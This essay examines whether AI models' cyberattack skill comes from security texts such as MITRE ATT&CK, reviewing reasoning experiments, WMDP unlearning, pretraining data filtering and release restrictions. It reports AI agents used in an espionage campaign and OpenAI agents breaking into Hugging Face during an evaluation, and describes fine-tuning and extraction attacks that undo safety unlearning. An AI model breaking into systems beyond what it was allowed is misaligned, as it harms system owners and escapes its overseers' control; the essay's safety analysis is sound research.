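Reasoning made a bigger difference. GPT-5 solved 7.7% of a 300-vulnerability sample from CyberGym with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when it reasoned at length. Its stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so a lack of security texts can't explain the lower score. Claude Sonnet 4 and two other models gained only modestly from extra reasoning, though.

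Anthropic's explanation of its own models also emphasises general skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and the abilities followed from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

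That account is plausible, but a company can avoid training a model specifically for attacks and still include millions of security pages in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could also teach much of what an attacker needs, such as finding the cause of a crash. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its most powerful model, and outsiders can't examine the training data.

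Anthropic similarly attributes an older result to general scaling. Without any special software, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better on simulated network attacks than the smaller Haiku 3.5, although Anthropic hadn't designed it to be better at them. But a larger model also retains more of its training data, so the comparison can't separate skill from stored knowledge.

Anthropic also says it experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. If that worked, the ability to attack must be at least partly separable from general skill. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview at security, but it is less capable overall too, so its weaker security skills don't show that the experiment succeeded.

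OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5-Cyber is mostly about access. In Mayoral-Vilches's summary, this version is more willing to help approved defenders, and the first preview was not meant to score higher on every security test. This suggests that the ordinary GPT-5.5 already had the ability but refused some requests to use it. The description doesn't show whether the ability came from security texts, practice or general training.

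### Matching an attack to ATT&CK afterwards

Reports on real attacks by AI systems are an obvious place to look for evidence, and may include a table of ATT&CK techniques. Anthropic says a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude to run much of a spying campaign in 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. An analyst could probably match most of what the AI did in either case to entries in ATT&CK.

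ATT&CK describes what almost any intruder does, so behaviour that matches it doesn't show that the models learned those techniques from it. Intruders were stealing passwords and moving between computers long before the catalogue existed, and their behaviour also matches it very well, even though they couldn't have read it.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a match should change anyone's mind:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if learned from ATT&CK) / P(match if learned elsewhere)

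Suppose an attack by a model that learned from ATT&CK would match the catalogue 99% of the time, and an attack by a model that learned elsewhere would match it 98% of the time. A match is then about 1.01 times as likely if the model learned from ATT&CK. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would, after seeing a match, raise their probability that the model learned from ATT&CK from 50% to 50.3%.

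Some details of an attack would be better evidence. If the agent's log showed it opening a page on MITRE's website, that would establish that it looked something up there. If the agent copied a mistake that appears in only one published write-up, it had probably read that write-up or something based on it. Technique numbers in the agent's own notes would show that it knew the catalogue, but not that it needed the catalogue to carry out the attack.

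### Removing knowledge after training

If attacks depend on stored security knowledge, removing that knowledge should make a model worse at them. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. The main published test of it on cybersecurity is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The cyber questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information to keeping control of a computer.

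Their method, CUT, changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers compared these numbers for two prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice at a topic such as penetration testing and one telling it that it was an expert. The difference gave them a direction, h, from expert to novice. They then trained the model to reduce this quantity:

‖new(s) − (old(s) + c·h)‖² + α‖new(w) − old(w)‖²

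Here old and new are the internal numbers before and after the change, s is a security text, and w is a text from Wikipedia. The first part pushes the model towards the novice's response to security texts, by an amount set by c. The second part keeps the model's response to everything else the same, and α sets how much weight this part gets.

| Model | Cyber questions, before | Cyber questions, after | General exam, before | General exam, after |
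|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 42.9% | 24.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 45.8% | 29.2% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 25%, so Zephyr lost all the knowledge the questions could measure, and Yi lost most of it. But if a model either knows an answer or guesses, the two models had known only about a quarter of the answers to begin with.

The test also used only written questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into an attack. A model with a low score may be more dangerous than it looks if it can work out methods from general programming knowledge or find them on the web.

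Unlearning removed more than the researchers intended. Zephyr kept its scores on college computer science but did much worse on the general exam's questions about computer security, which include introductory material. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text to show the model what to keep, so the method had no examples of harmless security knowledge.

The knowledge may also have been recoverable. Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to extract one cyber answer from the altered Yi model. It failed after 2,500 steps, although the same attack took fewer than 50 steps on the original. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers have usually undone such safeguards by fine-tuning the model for a few hundred steps or fewer. This is a serious weakness for models that anyone can download and modify.

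### Leaving the text out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data, so that the model would never learn it. Their filter first looked for documents that contained at least two terms associated with such threats, such as "pathogen". In the lighter version, a classifier then judged some of these documents, and in the stricter version the researchers removed them all. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data.

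The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but showed no loss of general ability. They still did poorly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

This is much closer to the experiment needed for ATT&CK, since the models differed mainly in their training data. But O'Brien and colleagues tested the models only on multiple-choice biology questions, and there are several reasons to doubt that the result would apply to cyberattacks.

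They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, filtering would probably keep a model from learning about T1566 without making it much worse at using a computer.

The missing text would also be easier to restore in security than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker may struggle to collect enough good biological text for fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues have already published 2.57 billion tokens of security text, more than eight times what O'Brien and colleagues used in their largest attempt to undo the filter.

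Choosing what to remove would be harder too. Words such as "exploit", "payload" and "injection" appear in a great deal of harmless computing documentation, whereas a word like "pathogen" is a fairly good sign of a biology document's subject. Even the stricter biology filter removed 8.4% of pretraining documents.

Filtering parts of documents may reduce this problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that removing individual tokens about medicine harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. Token filtering also worked better in larger models. In the largest, the effect on medical text was equivalent to making training 7,000 times less efficient. A similar filter could in principle remove the account of an exploit from an incident write-up and keep the advice on repairs. But medicine also depends mostly on knowledge, and Rathi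 and Radford didn't test whether their models could carry out a long task.

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from looking up what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a research abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. Adding an unlearning method similar to CUT stopped them from using the abstracts, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. An agent with web access can find equivalent text for almost every known attack technique.

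### Should developers withhold these texts?

The argument for withholding these texts from training is strongest for models that people can download. Developers can't monitor the use of these models or recall them, and users can remove refusals by fine-tuning. A model that never learned something can't reveal it, however clever the prompt. Even a partial gap in its knowledge would slow attackers down, especially the least skilled, who have also gained the most from recent agents. Sperisen and colleagues note that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code that better programmers had written, whereas Claude Code can now write it for them on request.

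That last point also weakens the argument, because removing published exploits from the training data may not stop a model that can write exploits itself. Withholding published texts is less useful when more of a model's ability comes from reasoning and practice.

A model that can look these texts up depends even less on having been trained on them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, and they conclude that the model then adds little. This makes sense for a chatbot that only passes on what it finds, but an agent can also act on it. The danger then comes from what the agent does with the text, and filtering the text out of its training data leaves most of that danger in place.

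Much of the harm from removing these texts would fall on defenders. Li and colleagues warn that making models unlearn security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attack skills alone overlook how much AI may also be helping defenders. A determined attacker can fine-tune a downloaded model on the missing text, which a hospital's small security team probably can't do.

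*Position* (2026) raises a further, political objection, arguing that the tools researchers build to filter training data could serve a censor equally well. Keyword filters can remove mentions of a specific event, and classifiers can remove a whole point of view. Although a list of ATT&CK techniques isn't a political opinion, a government could adapt the same software to filter out political content, and users would find it hard to notice what was missing from a model's training data.

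Developers can instead restrict who uses the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an altered model and approved security professionals the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model that can consult a restricted database when a trusted user needs it. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5-Cyber gives approved defenders fewer refusals. These measures only work while the developer controls the model. They also exclude some defenders, because, as Mayoral-Vilches points out, much security work takes place on networks cut off from the internet. (His company supplies data for training private models, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.)

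The case for withholding ATT&CK from training data looks weak, because its entries are general, its contents are widely available online, and its main users are defenders. Working exploits and detailed exercise solutions are a more plausible target, since they can be applied more directly in an attack and Cyber-Zero suggests that a model can learn from the solutions. Withholding them would help only if it made a model noticeably worse at attacking, and the published filtering experiments on biology and medicine can't establish whether it would.
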